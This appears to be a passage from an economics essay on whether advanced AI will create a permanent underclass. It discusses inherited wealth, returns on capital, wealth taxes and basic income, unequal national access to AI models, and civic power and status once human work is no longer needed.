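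Now suppose their incomes stay the same, but a neighbour who receives $1 million a year from shares also wants the flat and can bid up to $300,000. Nora's extra $30,000 of pay, which may be a premium for initiative, no longer affects who gets the flat. Higher pay helps people get positional goods only when the other bidders also live on wages.

Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but doubt that these buyers would want the roughly one million single-family homes around Kansas City. Ordinary people might therefore be priced out of the best locations but still have a decent place to live.

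How much this loss matters depends on whether people judge what they have on its own or against what others have. TBPN Digest's *AI, inequality, and the 22nd century* (2026), a summary of a talk show, reports the technology analyst Ben Thompson's view that people fixate on having less than others even when they have plenty. If he is right, growth alone won't end resentment about rank. But a person who envies the view from her neighbour's house is still much better off than one who cannot pay for food, so the argument from positional goods is no reason to doubt that growth is worth having.

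### Whether fortunes last

In Firstlinks' *There will be no permanent underclass* (April 2026), the finance writer Nick Maggiulli argues that elites are temporary because heirs eventually lose the family's money. Cornelius Vanderbilt was the richest man in the world, but when 120 of his descendants met in 1973, none was a millionaire. Maggiulli adds that talent and temperament tend to return to the average over generations, and that past technologies created new jobs for the people they displaced.

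One family is weak evidence, and AI might remove some of the reasons fortunes disappear. A foolish heir could do little damage if AI chose his investments and a trust limited his spending. New entrepreneurs could not overtake him if AI ran the new companies for existing investors. Families would still divide their wealth among their children, but this would close the gaps between families slowly. If Leo's descendants have three children each, Maya's have two, and everything else is equal, his family's tenfold lead per person lasts nearly six generations.

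There could also be a permanent underclass without a permanent elite. If the Vanderbilts' wealth had passed to other rich families, people without capital would have been no better off. For them, the important question is whether someone who starts with nothing can rise, and Maggiulli's answer depends on people still having useful work to do.

Returns on capital may not stay high enough for wages to become unimportant. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) argues that rapid progress makes last year's machines obsolete. A chip that earns half its price in a year but loses 40% of its value gives its owner a return of only 10%. He adds that capital grows without limit only if returns after such losses always exceed what savers require, perhaps 3% to 5% a year. If returns fell to 5%, Maya could catch up with Leo in 20 years by saving $72,000 a year instead of $185,000. That would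 be difficult, but possible for someone whose initiative earned very high pay.

### Taxes and transfers

Governments can change who owns capital, whatever the market does. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier in one respect, because society would no longer need to reward hard work and entrepreneurship with high incomes. They favour a steeply progressive tax on capital and especially on large inheritances.

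Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, compared redistribution policies in a computer model. Without redistribution, the Gini coefficient for wealth was about 0.63. Taxes on wealth lowered it to about 0.15, while income taxes that paid for a universal basic income barely changed it. A basic income can cover food and rent without making anyone an owner. In the model, it also led to runaway government debt when the tax base was too small to pay for it.

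Wossnig allows for people hiding their wealth or moving it abroad, but estimates how much they would do so from their responses to past taxes. Trammell and Patel expect capital to become more mobile, because robot factories would not need to be near skilled workers. Fast growth would also make it easier to move capital abroad. If an investor puts all new investment in a country with lower taxes, the portion of her capital there takes about a decade to double at a 5% return, but no more than a year at a 100% return. A wealth tax might therefore work less well than in Wossnig's model unless countries agreed on it.

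Albrecht objects that taxes on capital would hurt workers as long as production still needs their labor. Savers who keep less of their returns invest less, so workers have fewer machines and earn lower wages. This is a strong objection to taxing capital heavily too early, but it loses its force if human work stops contributing much to production.

City Journal warns that an AI-funded basic income would itself create an underclass, by paying people not to work and supporting the social problems that "underclass" once described. Transfers have sometimes reduced employment, though trials of small cash payments found small effects. The argument assumes that jobs remain. If nobody would pay Maya enough to live on, she could not support herself by working even without a basic income.

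Extreme inequality may also provoke a political reaction. Noema's *Extreme Inequality Presages The Revolt Against It* argues that the more extreme and lasting the concentration of wealth, the more extreme the remedy. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) worries that AI has arrived when political power is already very unequal, which could make moderate remedies harder to pass.

### The gap between countries

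A country can tax and regulate AI companies most easily if they are based there. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht therefore thinks Americans worry too much about becoming an underclass, because they can vote to share the gains. He worries more about the 193 countries without a leading AI developer. Their workers would have to compete with AI, but their governments could not tax its makers as easily or decide who gets to use it.

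Access to the most capable models has already become political. When Anthropic first released its Mythos model in April 2026, the selected organisations included no firms or governments from outside the United States. Leicht says a few American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. The American government later used export controls to temporarily cut off access to another Anthropic model. A short delay may matter little to someone planning lessons, but it may matter a lot in finance or cyberattacks if a rival already has the newer model.

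Wossnig's model shows why ordinary redistribution may not work when a foreign company owns the AI. The company's profits leave the country as licence fees, so a tax on residents' wealth never reaches them, though a tax on the company's local revenue or on the fees can. If this outflow continues, foreigners in the model come to own about 70% of the country's capital, even when AI profits are a constant share of output.

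Poor countries could also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to combine imported machines with underused labour. Trammell and Patel expect each country's income to depend instead on how much capital it starts with. For an ambitious person in such a country, nationality might matter more than any personal trait. Even if she had as much initiative as anyone in San Francisco, she might not be allowed to use the same AI.

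Leicht's argument depends on the newest AI remaining much more useful than models a few months older, which he acknowledges is uncertain. He also expects living standards outside the leading countries to keep rising, so the loss he describes is mainly of relative wealth and influence. Low rank can leave a country militarily weak, which makes it more serious than envy between neighbours. He advises medium-sized economies to negotiate access to the best AI and use it well, rather than protect inferior versions of their own.

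### Initiative without pay

If taxes gave everyone a comfortable income and initiative no longer earned anything, initiative might still bring political influence. One person with AI agents could analyse a planning proposal, draft an alternative and run a campaign that used to need a staff. But Sharp and colleagues warn that wealthy groups could use many more agents to overwhelm a public consultation. If a town received 20,000 machine-written comments, its officials might stop reading them and count only verified residents. Someone who persuaded 500 neighbours to turn up would then have an advantage that a wealthy group could not easily buy.

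That advantage lasts only while residents' opinions count. Governments now need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and would need them less if machines filled those roles. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, which may remain widespread. This seems a poor foundation for democracy, since a threat such as an engineered virus endangers citizens more than machines. Their comparison with exercise is more convincing. When work stopped keeping people fit, many started going to the gym, and citizens may similarly have to make a deliberate effort to keep the political power they used to get from their jobs.

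Status is easier to separate from money. A woman who founds a choir or organises a chess tournament can earn the respect of everyone involved, even if an AI could sing or play better. High rank within one group is limited, because only one person can win the tournament. But people can form new groups, and someone who comes last at chess may be the best singer on her street. Initiative would help people find or create a group in which they matter, though it could not make them famous when millions of others are trying to be.

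Initiative and attention might matter more to a good life than they do now. A job gives people goals, a timetable and a reason to concentrate. Without one, they have to provide these themselves or let a device do it. A reader commenting on the City Journal article suggests that the real underclass could be people who become addicted to AI entertainment, and that people would need discipline to escape it. This is a guess, but such a division could persist even if everyone had the same income. Someone who wants to learn the cello could have an AI assistant remind her, choose the pieces and correct her mistakes, but she would still have to practise.
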